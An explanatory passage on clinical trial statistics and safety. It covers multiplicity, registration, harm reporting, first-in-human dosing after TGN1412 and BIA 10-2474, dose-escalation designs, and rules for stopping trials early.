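This is the problem of **multiplicity**. Outcomes in a real trial are usually correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat, but dividing patients by age, sex or severity adds further tests. (Repeated looks at one outcome over time also raise the error rate.)

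One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 20 tests, each then has a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false positive falls to just under 5%. But this also reduces power, and in the invented heart-attack trial the chance of detecting the benefit would fall from 67% to about 27%. Designers therefore usually name a single primary endpoint, which can use the whole 5%, and treat the other results as weaker evidence.

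### Registration and the analysis plan

Naming a primary outcome does little good if researchers can quietly replace it. The CONSORT guide describes a comparison of 102 trials' protocols with their published reports. In 62% of the trials, researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. In a second group of 48 trials, 40% had primary outcomes that differed between the protocol and the report. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

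**Registration** puts a trial's endpoints on public record. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and in September 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if it had been registered before the first participant enrolled. Registry entries often leave details of the analysis open, so researchers also write a statistical analysis plan. They should sign it off before the dataset closes, but may still change it for good reasons. In one trial, the monitoring board noticed, without comparing the arms, that too few patients were dying for the trial to reach its planned power. The investigators then added a composite of death and hospital admission as a second primary endpoint. Such a change is far more suspect if the people making it have seen the results by arm.

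To look for signs that registration matters, Kaplan and Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered before publication, but all 25 later ones were. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the later ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, so their investigators could have reported many more successes if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

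Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that the comparison cannot establish that registration caused the decline, because other changes around 2000 could have contributed. They found that placebo controls were about equally common in both periods, so a shift away from placebos is an unlikely explanation. But routine heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials.

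According to the paper's tables, funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry opened, so investigators registered those trials after they were under way. Registration could have discouraged them from switching endpoints at the end, but they had already chosen the original ones. Surrogates such as blood pressure or narrowing of the arteries were the primary outcome in about 16 of the 30 earlier trials and 4 of the 25 later ones. That shift does not explain the decline, because among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events, the share finding a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Registration probably accounts for part of this drop, but the data cannot show how much.

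### Harms that nobody listed

Two standards, both revised in 2025, set out what researchers should disclose, SPIRIT in protocols and CONSORT in reports of finished trials. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* has 34 items. Under it, a protocol should state the trial's objectives relating to harms, explain how the researchers will define and assess harms, and describe the statistical methods for comparing them. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has 30 items with matching requirements, including a new item on how researchers assessed harms. Reports should also give all harms or unintended events in each arm. The accompanying guide discourages reporting only harms above some frequency, and says that researchers should report a harm they checked for even if nobody had it.

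These are standards of disclosure, so a badly designed trial can meet them. Even so, many trial reports have not. The CONSORT guide cites a review of 184 drug trials published in leading journals in 2015 and 2016, in which 28% of the trials gave no details of how the researchers had collected data on harms.

Even with full disclosure, harms are harder to define in advance than benefits, because researchers know what benefit they hope for but may not have thought of the most important harm. No one planning a trial of thalidomide as a sedative would have named limb deformities as an endpoint. The CONSORT guide quotes a trial whose investigators wrote their criteria for tenosynovitis, a painful inflammation around the tendons, only after the first cases appeared. They could hardly have written them earlier, but criteria written after the first cases may fit those cases and miss milder ones that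 nobody had asked about.

Researchers therefore check every participant for the harms they expect, which makes the counts comparable between arms, and also record whatever else participants report. These reports can reveal unexpected harms, but they are uneven because one patient may mention a symptom that another doesn't. Staff must then sort the reports into categories, and if they file six cases of liver injury under "jaundice", "hepatitis" and "abnormal blood test", no category may look unusual.

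Multiplicity is also harder to handle for harms. If a trial of a harmless drug compares 200 kinds of adverse event at the 5% level, as many as ten could differ significantly between the arms by chance, about half of them to the drug's disadvantage. A strict correction would remove most of these false alarms but could also lead researchers to dismiss a real and serious harm. Researchers can instead treat an unexpected excess as a reason to look at other trials. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* advises listing plausible harms in the protocol as a minimum, and notes that a single trial is unlikely to identify rare and unpredictable ones. Pooling several trials might identify them, but only if researchers recorded harms similarly enough for the data to be combined.

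## The first doses in humans and how exposure is increased

Nobody can predict every harm a new drug might cause, so the first human trials limit how many people could be harmed. Researchers start with a dose they expect to do very little, give it to a few people, and raise it only after checking on them.

### The starting dose

The older way to choose a first dose starts with the **no observed adverse effect level** (NOAEL), the highest dose that causes no significant increase in adverse effects in animals compared with a control group. Small animals generally tolerate more drug per kilogram than large ones, so researchers scale this dose to humans by body surface area. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) gives standard numbers by which to divide the animal dose per kilogram: 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for most monkeys and 1.8 for dogs. If the results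 differ between species, researchers use the lowest unless another species is a better guide to humans.

Finally, they divide by a safety factor, normally 10, because people may be more sensitive than animals and because animals can't report symptoms such as headaches. The FDA advises a larger factor if, for example, the toxicity is irreversible or comes without warning signs, or if nobody has tried a drug with the same target in humans.

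An alternative way to choose the first dose starts from the **minimum anticipated biological effect level** (MABEL), the smallest dose that researchers expect to have any effect in people. They can estimate it partly from experiments on human cells, so the estimate depends less on animals responding as humans do.

The two methods can give very different answers. TGN1412 was an antibody that activated immune cells by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 3.1 gives 16 mg/kg for a person, and the usual safety factor of 10 reduces that to 1.6 mg/kg. The drug's developer, TeGenero, was more cautious and chose 0.1 mg/kg, 1/500 of the monkeys' dose.

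Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, later worked out what that dose would do to the receptors. A simplified version of her calculation uses the formula

share of receptors occupied = C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors, here 1.88 nanomoles per litre. A 70 kg man would receive 7 mg. Spread through 2.5 litres of plasma, that gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, so the drug would occupy 18.7 / 20.58, or 91%, of the receptors. For a drug that stimulates the immune system, Sims suggests starting below 10%, which requires a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what TeGenero chose. An experiment in which a related antibody made human immune cells multiply pointed to a similar figure, about 0.003 mg/kg. When researchers later measured occupancy in the laboratory,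 in *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*, they found 45 to 80% at TeGenero's dose. That is lower than the calculation suggests, but still far above 10%.

There is no standard method for calculating a MABEL. For instance, high receptor occupancy may be acceptable for a drug that blocks the receptor. Starting at a very low dose also means more dose increases before the drug can do anything useful, which matters much more to someone with advanced cancer than to a healthy volunteer.

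### From one person to the next

Most first trials in healthy volunteers begin with **single ascending doses**. Each person in a small group takes one dose, and the next group takes a higher one. In the **multiple ascending dose** part, people take the drug repeatedly, often for a week or more, to check whether it builds up in the body or does damage that a single dose does not.

Within each group, researchers use **sentinel dosing**, in which one person takes the drug first and the others wait. If the trial has a placebo, two people can go first, one on the drug and one on the placebo, so that nobody can tell from the timing who received the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) sets no standard waiting time, because the wait should depend on how long the drug stays in the body, how long its effects last and how much remains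 unknown.

Before moving to a higher dose, the researchers review symptoms, blood tests and drug concentrations from the current group, and any late problems in earlier groups. The protocol sets the largest permitted increase and a maximum exposure. Increases should be smaller where a slightly higher dose could have a much greater effect.

The protocol also contains **pausing rules**, conditions that halt dosing until someone has reviewed the case. The European Medicines Agency recommends that trials in healthy volunteers stop dosing after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group.

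### Finding the highest tolerable dose

Cancer trials often have a different aim. Many cancer drugs are toxic at any useful dose, and researchers have traditionally assumed that more drug works better, so they look for the highest dose that most patients can tolerate. They count dose-limiting toxicities, meaning side effects severe enough to argue against a higher dose. The traditional method is the **3+3 design**:

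1. Three patients take a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients take the next dose up.
2. If one of the three has one, three more patients take the same dose. If none of the new patients has one, the trial moves up.
3. If two or more patients at a dose have one, escalation ends, and the researchers normally choose the dose below.

If the true probability of such a toxicity is p, the trial can move up in two ways. Either the first three patients have no toxicity, or exactly one does and the next three have none. The chance of escalating is therefore

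(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

| True toxicity rate | Chance of escalating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule moves up from a dose that is toxic to half of patients about one time in six, and stops at a dose that is toxic to a fifth of them 29% of the time. The risk of stopping too early accumulates, because the trial has to pass every lower dose to reach the right one. Suppose five doses have true toxicity rates of 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60%, and doctors want the one with 30%. The formula implies that the 3+3 design would choose that dose in 24% of trials, and would choose a lower dose or none in 68%.

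The rule wastes information by ignoring the results at other doses. The **continual reassessment method** instead fits a curve to the results at all doses. One common version starts with a guess q of the toxicity rate at each dose and assumes that the true rate is q raised to a power θ, which is the same for every dose. If patients have more toxicity than expected, the estimate of θ falls and the estimated rate rises at every dose. The next patients receive the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target, usually with a rule against skipping untried doses.

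The **Bayesian optimal interval design** (BOIN) is simpler to run. Statisticians calculate two limits before the trial, and staff then compare the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with those limits. With a target of 30% and the usual settings, they raise the dose if the rate is below about 24%, lower it if the rate is above about 36%, and otherwise keep it the same. If two of six patients have a toxicity, staff following the 3+3 design abandon the dose, while those following BOIN treat more patients at it. BOIN also lets staff return to a dose they left after a few unlucky results.

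Statisticians compare designs by simulating thousands of trials with assumed true toxicity rates. In these simulations, the continual reassessment method and BOIN generally perform about equally well, and both choose the right dose more often than the 3+3 design and treat more patients near it. But the 3+3 design can expose fewer patients to excessive doses because it often stops early, though it also gives more patients too little drug to help them. The results depend on the assumed toxicity rates, and the developers of the newer designs ran many of the simulations.

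According to *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the FDA recognised BOIN as fit for purpose in 2021. Through Project Optimus, the agency has since moved cancer trials away from seeking the highest tolerable dose and towards seeking the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm.

### London, 2006: TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, in a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two a placebo. The protocol called for four dose groups, at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg, with at least 14 days of observation between them. But within the first group, staff gave the infusions only ten minutes apart. According to the timetable reconstructed in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received the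 drug at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, describes what followed. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, followed by back pain, vomiting, fever and, after about four hours, falling blood pressure. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. The men's lungs and kidneys began to fail, and all six were in intensive care within 16 hours. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six men survived, but some had lasting harm.

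The first symptoms appeared at 08:50, possibly in the first man treated. By then, four men had received the drug and the fifth infusion was due. Waiting two hours after the first infusion would probably have spared five of the six men.

The UK regulator found that the drug was properly made and that the staff had followed the approved protocol. TeGenero had foreseen the possibility of a cytokine storm but considered the risk low. The protocol sent blood samples to an outside laboratory, so the results were not available as the men deteriorated. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the monkeys did not have this reaction because, unlike humans, they lack CD28 on the immune cells that caused the storm. A larger safety factor could have helped only by luck, since the monkey data contained no information about the reaction.

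A government-appointed expert group recommended that trials of higher-risk drugs give the first dose to one person, then wait long enough for reactions to appear before dosing anyone else, according to a summary by CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. The Royal Statistical Society similarly saw no compelling reason to treat volunteers at the same time except speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements.

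### Rennes, 2016: BIA 10-2474

BIA 10-2474 was a pill that the Portuguese company Bial hoped would treat pain and other conditions. It blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like molecules. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat et al., 2016) reports that 84 healthy volunteers had taken part in earlier groups by January 2016 without a severe adverse event. Single doses had reached 100 mg, and repeated doses had reached 20 mg a day for ten days.

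The next group was to take 50 mg a day, with six people on the drug and two on placebo, all starting together. On the fifth day one of the six fell ill and went to hospital. The staff gave the other five another dose the next morning, and French health inspectors later criticised the staff for not checking his condition first. The hospitalised man became brain-dead and died. Of the four volunteers who let Kerbrat and colleagues describe their cases, three had developed a rapidly worsening neurological illness (HealthDay (2016)).

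Single doses had not been a useful guide to the risk of repeated doses. By the fifth day the volunteers had taken up to 250 mg in total, more than the 200 mg that people in the previous group had taken over ten days. The expert committee of the French regulator, ANSM, concluded that the drug was poorly selective for the enzyme FAAH and had probably built up in the brain. In its final report, quoted by Le Quotidien du Médecin, the committee also criticised repeated doses far above those needed to block the enzyme completely. According to IFLScience, animal research had suggested that a dose about 40 times lower would be enough. The committee also questioned the jump from 20 to 50 mg, when an earlier step had only doubled the dose from 2.5 to 5 mg.

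Other FAAH inhibitors had caused nothing similar in hundreds of people, and American and European regulators concluded that BIA 10-2474 caused the damage by acting on something other than FAAH (*Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*). In 2017, researchers found that BIA 10-2474 also blocked several enzymes that break down fats, while another FAAH inhibitor did not (BioCentury's *Team describes off-target effects of Bial's FAAH inhibitor* (2017)).

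It is less clear whether the animal studies should have stopped the trial. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports deaths among animals at high doses and poor coordination at lower ones. Yet ANSM's *Summary of conclusions* (2016) stated that the animal results met the requirements for starting human tests. Bial pointed out that the final report had identified no breach of the rules (Medical Xpress, 2016).

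### The European rules of 2017

The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on these trials in 2007, in response to the London disaster. After Rennes, it extended the guideline to trials that combine single and repeated doses under one protocol. The agency adopted the revision in July 2017, and it took effect in February 2018.

Several of its recommendations are directly relevant to the Rennes trial. Researchers should normally use sentinel dosing in every group, including those on repeated doses. The single-dose part should already have covered the drug concentrations expected from repeated dosing. Healthy volunteers should generally not receive doses above the range in which the drug has its intended effect, and researchers should consider the point at which it fully blocks its target. After a serious reaction, the sponsor should tell investigators and participants before anyone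 takes another dose. By contrast, the FDA's 2005 guidance, which the agency still lists as final, covers only the starting dose.

The limit on exposure would probably have helped most in the Rennes trial, because it would have made 50 mg a day hard to justify. Dosing a sentinel volunteer first would have protected the others only if they had waited at least five days before starting.

### What stepwise exposure can and cannot do

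If staff dose one person every t hours and a harm takes T hours to appear, about 1 + T/t people will have taken the drug when the first falls ill. A long enough wait between doses therefore limits a fast, common toxicity to one person. If the wait is too short, the review between groups still limits the harm to one group. In London, the 14-day gap protected the 24 volunteers who were due to follow. The staged release of AI models relies on similar reasoning.

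Starting volunteers a short time apart gives little protection against a toxicity that develops slowly. If the volunteers in Rennes had started a day apart, five of them would have begun treatment by the day the first fell ill, although the later ones would have taken fewer doses. Waiting becomes impractical when harm takes weeks or months to appear, as it did in a 1993 trial in which the antiviral drug fialuridine killed five patients.

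Rare harms are a separate problem because the first people to take the drug probably won't experience them. If a drug seriously injures one person in 100, there is a 94% chance that no one in a group of six will be seriously injured. Even with 80 people, the upper end of a typical phase 1 trial, there is a 45% chance of seeing no serious injuries, and each group without one will have seemed a good reason to give the drug to more people.

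## When to stop a trial early

In the early 1990s, researchers in France and the United States tested whether the drug AZT could keep pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. They planned to enrol 636 pairs of mother and child. By the time they knew the HIV status of 363 babies, 13 in the AZT arm had the virus, against 40 in the placebo arm. Although they had little more than half of the planned data, the researchers stopped the trial rather than give placebo to many more women, and they offered AZT to the women already on placebo.

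An **interim analysis** is a look at the accumulating results before a trial is complete. It can spare participants an inferior treatment, but each additional look makes it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for a real effect.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers often judge a difference between two arms by dividing it by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The result is called a **z-score**. The usual threshold for a significant result is a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction, which would occur in 5% of trials if the drug did nothing. In the AZT trial the z-score was 4.03, and a score at least that far from zero would occur by chance in about one in 18,000 trials.

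The 5% chance of a false positive applies only if researchers check the results once. If they test a useless drug, check the results five times at equal intervals, and stop as soon as the z-score passes 1.96, the chance that they will wrongly declare an effect is 14.2%, according to course slides from the University of Washington. The chance is 8.3% with two checks, 19.3% with ten, and 24.8% with twenty.

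The z-score of a useless drug drifts up and down as patients join. A lucky early run can push it past 1.96, and more data would usually bring it back. But researchers who stop at the first crossing never collect those data, so they report a temporary fluctuation as a final result. Five independent tests would give at least one false positive 22.6% of the time. The rate for five looks at the same trial is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

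### Three stopping boundaries

A **stopping boundary** is a threshold set in advance. If the results cross it at an interim analysis, the trial should end. To keep the overall type I error near 5%, the boundary must be stricter than a z-score of 1.96 for at least some of the analyses. Statisticians proposed three well-known versions in the 1970s.

Suppose a trial with two equal arms will run until 200 patients have died, with an analysis of the data after every 40 deaths. The z-score is roughly the difference in deaths between the arms divided by the square root of the total deaths so far. The table gives each threshold and, in brackets, the smallest difference in deaths that reaches it.

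| Look | Deaths so far | Haybittle-Peto | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3.00 (20) | 2.41 (16) | 4.56 (30) |
| 2 | 80 | 3.00 (28) | 2.41 (22) | 3.23 (30) |
| 3 | 120 | 3.00 (34) | 2.41 (28) | 2.63 (30) |
| 4 | 160 | 3.00 (38) | 2.41 (32) | 2.28 (30) |
| 5 | 200 | 1.96 (28) | 2.41 (36) | 2.04 (30) |

The **Haybittle-Peto** boundary requires very strong evidence to stop at any interim look, then uses the ordinary threshold at the final analysis. It is easy to use, but the total false-positive rate slightly exceeds 5%. *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years* (Anderson, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 5.25% for four equally spaced analyses, which a slightly stricter final test corrects. Because the threshold drops suddenly at the end, a trial can succeed even though its latest results went against the drug. For example, 36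 fewer deaths in the drug arm than in the control arm is too weak a result to stop the trial at the fourth interim look, but the trial succeeds if that lead then shrinks to 28 by the final analysis.

The **Pocock** boundary uses the same threshold at every analysis. This makes it easier to stop early but makes the final threshold stricter, so the trial needs more patients to keep its power. In an example from the slides, a trial with a single analysis needs 165 patients in each arm for 90% power. With four analyses, it needs about 195 using a Pocock-type boundary, but only 168 using an O'Brien-Fleming one. Pocock later advised against using his boundary.

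The **O'Brien-Fleming** threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of looks so far. In this trial, this requires a lead of 30 deaths at every look. At the first look, after 40 deaths, that means a split of 35 to 5, so only a very large effect would stop the trial. At the final look the threshold is close to 1.96, so the interim looks reduce power only slightly.

### Spending the error allowance

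The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. In practice, committees meet when their members are available, and deaths rarely occur at the planned rate. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed that designers specify how much of the type I error a trial may use up by each stage, and calculate each threshold when the look takes place. This method is called **alpha spending**, after the Greek letter statisticians use for the error rate.

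Let t be the fraction of the planned information collected so far. In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths divided by the number planned. The most widely used spending function is

α\*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the trial allows a 2.5% error in the direction of benefit, z is 2.2414. The function is close to zero early on and reaches the full 2.5% at t = 1.

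Suppose the committee for the 200-death trial can meet only after 58 and 110 deaths. At the first meeting, t is 0.29 and the formula allows an error of 0.003%, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.00. The committee sees 20 deaths on the drug and 38 on placebo, which gives a z-score of 18/√58, or 2.36. That would be significant in an ordinary test, but it is below the threshold, so the trial continues.

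By the second meeting there have been 40 deaths on the drug and 70 on placebo, so t is 0.55 and the cumulative allowance has grown to 0.25%. The statistician sets the threshold at 2.81 so that, if the drug does nothing, the probability of crossing at either meeting is 0.25%. The z-score is 2.86, so the result crosses the boundary. If it had not, the threshold at 200 deaths would have been 1.97.

Lan and DeMets also offered the function α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t], which imitates Pocock's boundary. It allows an error of 1.0% by the 58th death, with a threshold of about 2.32, so the trial would have ended at the first meeting had it used this function.

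Designers don't have to fix the number or dates of interim analyses in advance, but those choices must not depend on the results. If a committee sees a z-score just short of the boundary and calls an extra meeting a month later because of it, the false-positive rate may exceed its planned limit.

### Stopping for futility

A trial may also stop because it has little chance of showing a benefit. **Conditional power** is the probability that the final result will be significant, given the results so far and an assumption about the data still to come. With z the current z-score and c the final threshold, the formula is

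conditional power = Φ{[z√t + θ(1 − t) − c] / √(1 − t)}

Here θ is the z-score that the whole trial would produce on average if the assumption is right. Suppose that the 200-death trial has 90% power to detect a 37% cut in the death rate, which makes θ equal to 3.24. This time, the second meeting finds 58 deaths on the drug and 52 on placebo, so z is −0.57. The formula then gives

Φ[(−0.42 + 1.46 − 1.97) / 0.67] = Φ(−1.40) ≈ 0.08

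Even if the drug works as well as the designers hoped, and the first 110 deaths were bad luck, the trial has only an 8% chance of success. Committees commonly consider stopping when this chance falls below 10 or 20%. It rarely falls that low before a quarter of the data are in, because the calculation still depends mostly on the designers' optimistic assumption about the drug.

Other evidence can matter as much as conditional power. The Cardiovascular Inflammation Reduction Trial tested whether low-dose methotrexate, an anti-inflammatory drug, prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The monitoring board recommended stopping in March 2018, after 4,786 of a planned 7,000 people had joined, even though conditional power was still 28%. The results had crossed a separate boundary for lack of benefit, the drug had not lowered a blood marker of inflammation, and trials of similar drugs had found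 smaller effects than this trial was designed to detect.

Some futility rules stop a trial much more readily. *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* describes a trial of an experimental antidepressant with one interim look, after 59 of a planned 134 patients. The trial would stop if the one-sided p-value exceeded 0.59, which would happen if patients on the drug did even slightly worse than those on placebo. The p-value was 0.77, so the trial ended.

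A futility rule reduces power somewhat, because it stops a few trials that would have gone on to show a benefit. It can't cause a false claim of benefit. Regulators prefer designers to calculate the type I error as if the futility rule did not exist, so that the committee can continue a trial despite the rule without raising the error rate above its planned limit.

An apparently futile trial is sometimes worth continuing. In May 2001 the board monitoring the Women's Health Initiative was convinced that neither of its hormone trials would show a benefit for the heart. It let both continue because doctors were already prescribing hormones widely and would change their practice only if the results were unequivocal. The investigators in the Testosterone Trials, which tested another widely used product in older men, planned no futility rule, partly because they wanted full data on harm to the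 prostate and heart.

### Looser boundaries for harm

Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. Researchers want strong evidence of benefit because a false claim could expose many future patients to a useless drug. Demanding equally strong evidence of harm would be hard to justify while participants are still taking the drug. In the second stage of CAST, the board allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding benefit. A large trial of a rotavirus vaccine had a separate stopping boundary for a rare bowel disorder.

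Suppose a drug doubles the risk of death in the 200-death trial with five looks. If the committee used the O'Brien-Fleming boundary for both benefit and harm, the trial would stop at the first look less than 1% of the time. If it used a threshold of 1.96 for harm, the trial would stop at that look about half the time.

Stopping more readily for harm also causes more false alarms. A threshold of 1.96 at each of five looks would stop about 7% of trials of a drug with no effect on deaths, compared with 2.5% for an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. Monitoring several harms raises the risk further. If a committee monitors ten unrelated harms at 2.5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22%. Each false alarm could deprive patients of a good drug, and few companies would pay to repeat the trial.

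These errors don't make a regulator more likely to approve a useless drug, so designers can set the safety boundary separately. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a safety boundary is particularly useful when the benefit may take time to appear, or when some patients may face a high risk early in treatment.

### Bayesian monitoring of toxicity

Small early trials often have no control arm, and doctors may want to know the probability that a drug's toxicity rate exceeds some limit. Researchers can calculate this probability directly with **Bayesian** methods. They begin with a **prior**, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the toxicity rate before the trial, and update it as results arrive to get the **posterior**.

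Suppose doctors will accept serious toxicity in at most 20% of patients. They choose a Beta(1, 4) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen one toxicity in five patients. After x toxicities in n patients, the posterior is Beta(1 + x, 4 + n − x). Under the protocol, they stop the trial if the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 20% is more than 90%.

After ten patients, the trial continues if there have been four toxicities (a probability of 87%) but stops if there have been five (96%). If the doctors check again after 20 and 30 patients, the stopping rule is seven toxicities at 20 patients and ten at 30.

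The rule's guarantee depends on the prior. If the true toxicity rates of the drugs that doctors test follow the prior, at least 90% of the drugs they stop testing will be too toxic, however often they look at the data. The rule doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate for any one drug, but designers can calculate it. With these three looks, the trial would stop 12% of the time for a drug whose true rate is exactly 20%, and 86% of the time for one whose rate is 40%.

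A more confident prior would change the decision. If the doctors had started with a prior equivalent to seeing four toxicities in 20 patients, five in the first ten would give a probability of only 89%, and they would continue the trial. Continuing might be reasonable if the prior came from good data on a similar drug, but would put patients at risk if it came from optimism.

Statisticians also use Bayesian rules to stop trials for benefit. Anderson and colleagues cite work showing that a weak prior centred on no effect leads to thresholds like Pocock's, while a strong one leads to thresholds like O'Brien and Fleming's. The strong prior makes early stopping hard because it has most influence when there are few data.

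### Methods that allow a look at any moment

Harms can occur between scheduled meetings. **Anytime-valid** methods let researchers check the data after every event, and stop or continue for any reason, without raising the type I error rate above its limit. Many of these methods use an **e-value**, a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis (here, that the drug is harmless) is true.

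An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis. In a trial with two equal arms, each new case of a rare adverse event is equally likely to occur in either arm if the drug is harmless. The gambler bets that the drug doubles the risk, which would put two thirds of the events in the drug arm. Each event in the drug arm then multiplies the gambler's money by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and each event in the placebo arm multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3.

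For a harmless drug, the average multiplier is ½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair and no rule for when to stop can make it profitable on average. If the stake reached 20 in more than one trial in 20, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would make an average profit. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality.

Suppose that the 18th event brings the totals to 15 on the drug and 3 on placebo. The e-value is

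(4/3)¹⁵ × (2/3)³ ≈ 22

The e-value has passed 20 after 18 events, so the researchers can report evidence of harm at the 5% level. They didn't need to plan an analysis at that point, and they could have checked the e-value after each of the previous 17 events.

That freedom makes harm harder to detect. A single one-sided test scheduled at 18 events would have needed a split of only 13 to 5. When a committee can keep to a few planned looks, alpha spending usually gives more power for the same number of patients. The 5% guarantee also covers only false alarms, so the test can still miss a real harm. If the drug raises the risk by 20% instead of doubling it, the gambler's bet is too large, and the e-value will tend to shrink as events accumulate. Statisticians can reduce this problem by averaging the e-values from several bets, since the average is also an e-value.

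### Draft guidance from regulators

A trial that may stop early is one kind of **adaptive design**, in which researchers change a trial as results accumulate, following a plan made in advance. In other kinds, they might drop a dose or enrol more patients. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, is meant to give regulators a common approach to such trials. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation in June 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies broadly welcomed the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than a conventional one.

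E20, the ICH guideline on adaptive trial designs, still appears to be a draft in late 2026. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list it among the guidelines that ICH adopted or advanced at its June assembly. The FDA's page for *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) labels it "not for implementation".

The FDA's guidance on Bayesian methods also appears to be unfinished. The agency announced a draft in the Federal Register (2026) on 12 January and invited comments until 13 March. The draft mainly concerns using Bayesian methods to draw the main conclusions of pivotal trials, on which approval depends. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), sponsors should define success explicitly, justify their priors and work out in advance how the design would perform.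 The last requirement means sponsors can't rely on the posterior probability alone.

### Do early stops exaggerate benefits?

All these methods limit the chance of a wrong decision, but they don't ensure that the estimated effect is accurate. In the 200-death trial, the result crosses the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the first look only if at least 35 of the 40 deaths are in the placebo group. If the trial stops there, the estimated reduction in deaths will be about 85% or more, even if the true reduction is 37%.

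*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not, to estimate how much the stopped trials exaggerated the benefit. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the relative risk was 0.80 in the completed trials of a drug, for example, it would typically be about 0.57 in the stopped ones. The gap was largest where the stopped trial had fewer than 500 events, and a formal stopping rule made no clear difference. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

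Statisticians including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected to comparing trials that stopped early with trials that continued. Trials with lucky early data stop, so the ones that continue have had worse luck than average and tend to underestimate the benefit. A gap between the two groups' estimates would therefore appear even if every trial were well run.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that many teams run the 200-death trial with a single interim look at 100 deaths, using the O'Brien-Fleming boundary for two looks, and that the drug truly cuts the death rate by 37%. About 31% of the trials stop at the interim look, and they report an average cut of about 50%. The rest report an average cut of about 33%. The ratio of the relative risk in the stopped trials to that in the rest is 0.76, not far from the 0.71 that Bassler and colleagues found. Yet the average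 across all the trials, weighted by their number of deaths, equals the true effect exactly on the logarithmic scale.

The objection is convincing for pooled evidence. Reviewers who leave out trials that stopped early will underestimate the benefit, because they discard the luckiest results. But a doctor often has only one trial to go on, and if it stopped early, the true benefit is probably smaller than reported. The bias is worst when a trial stops after few events, which is a strong argument for boundaries that make very early stopping difficult.

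### What early stopping does to knowledge of harms

A trial that stops early for benefit also yields less information about harms. Suppose a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, and a trial is due to give it to 2,000 people. The chance of seeing no injuries in the full trial is 14%. If the trial stops after 1,100 people have taken the drug, that chance rises to 33%.

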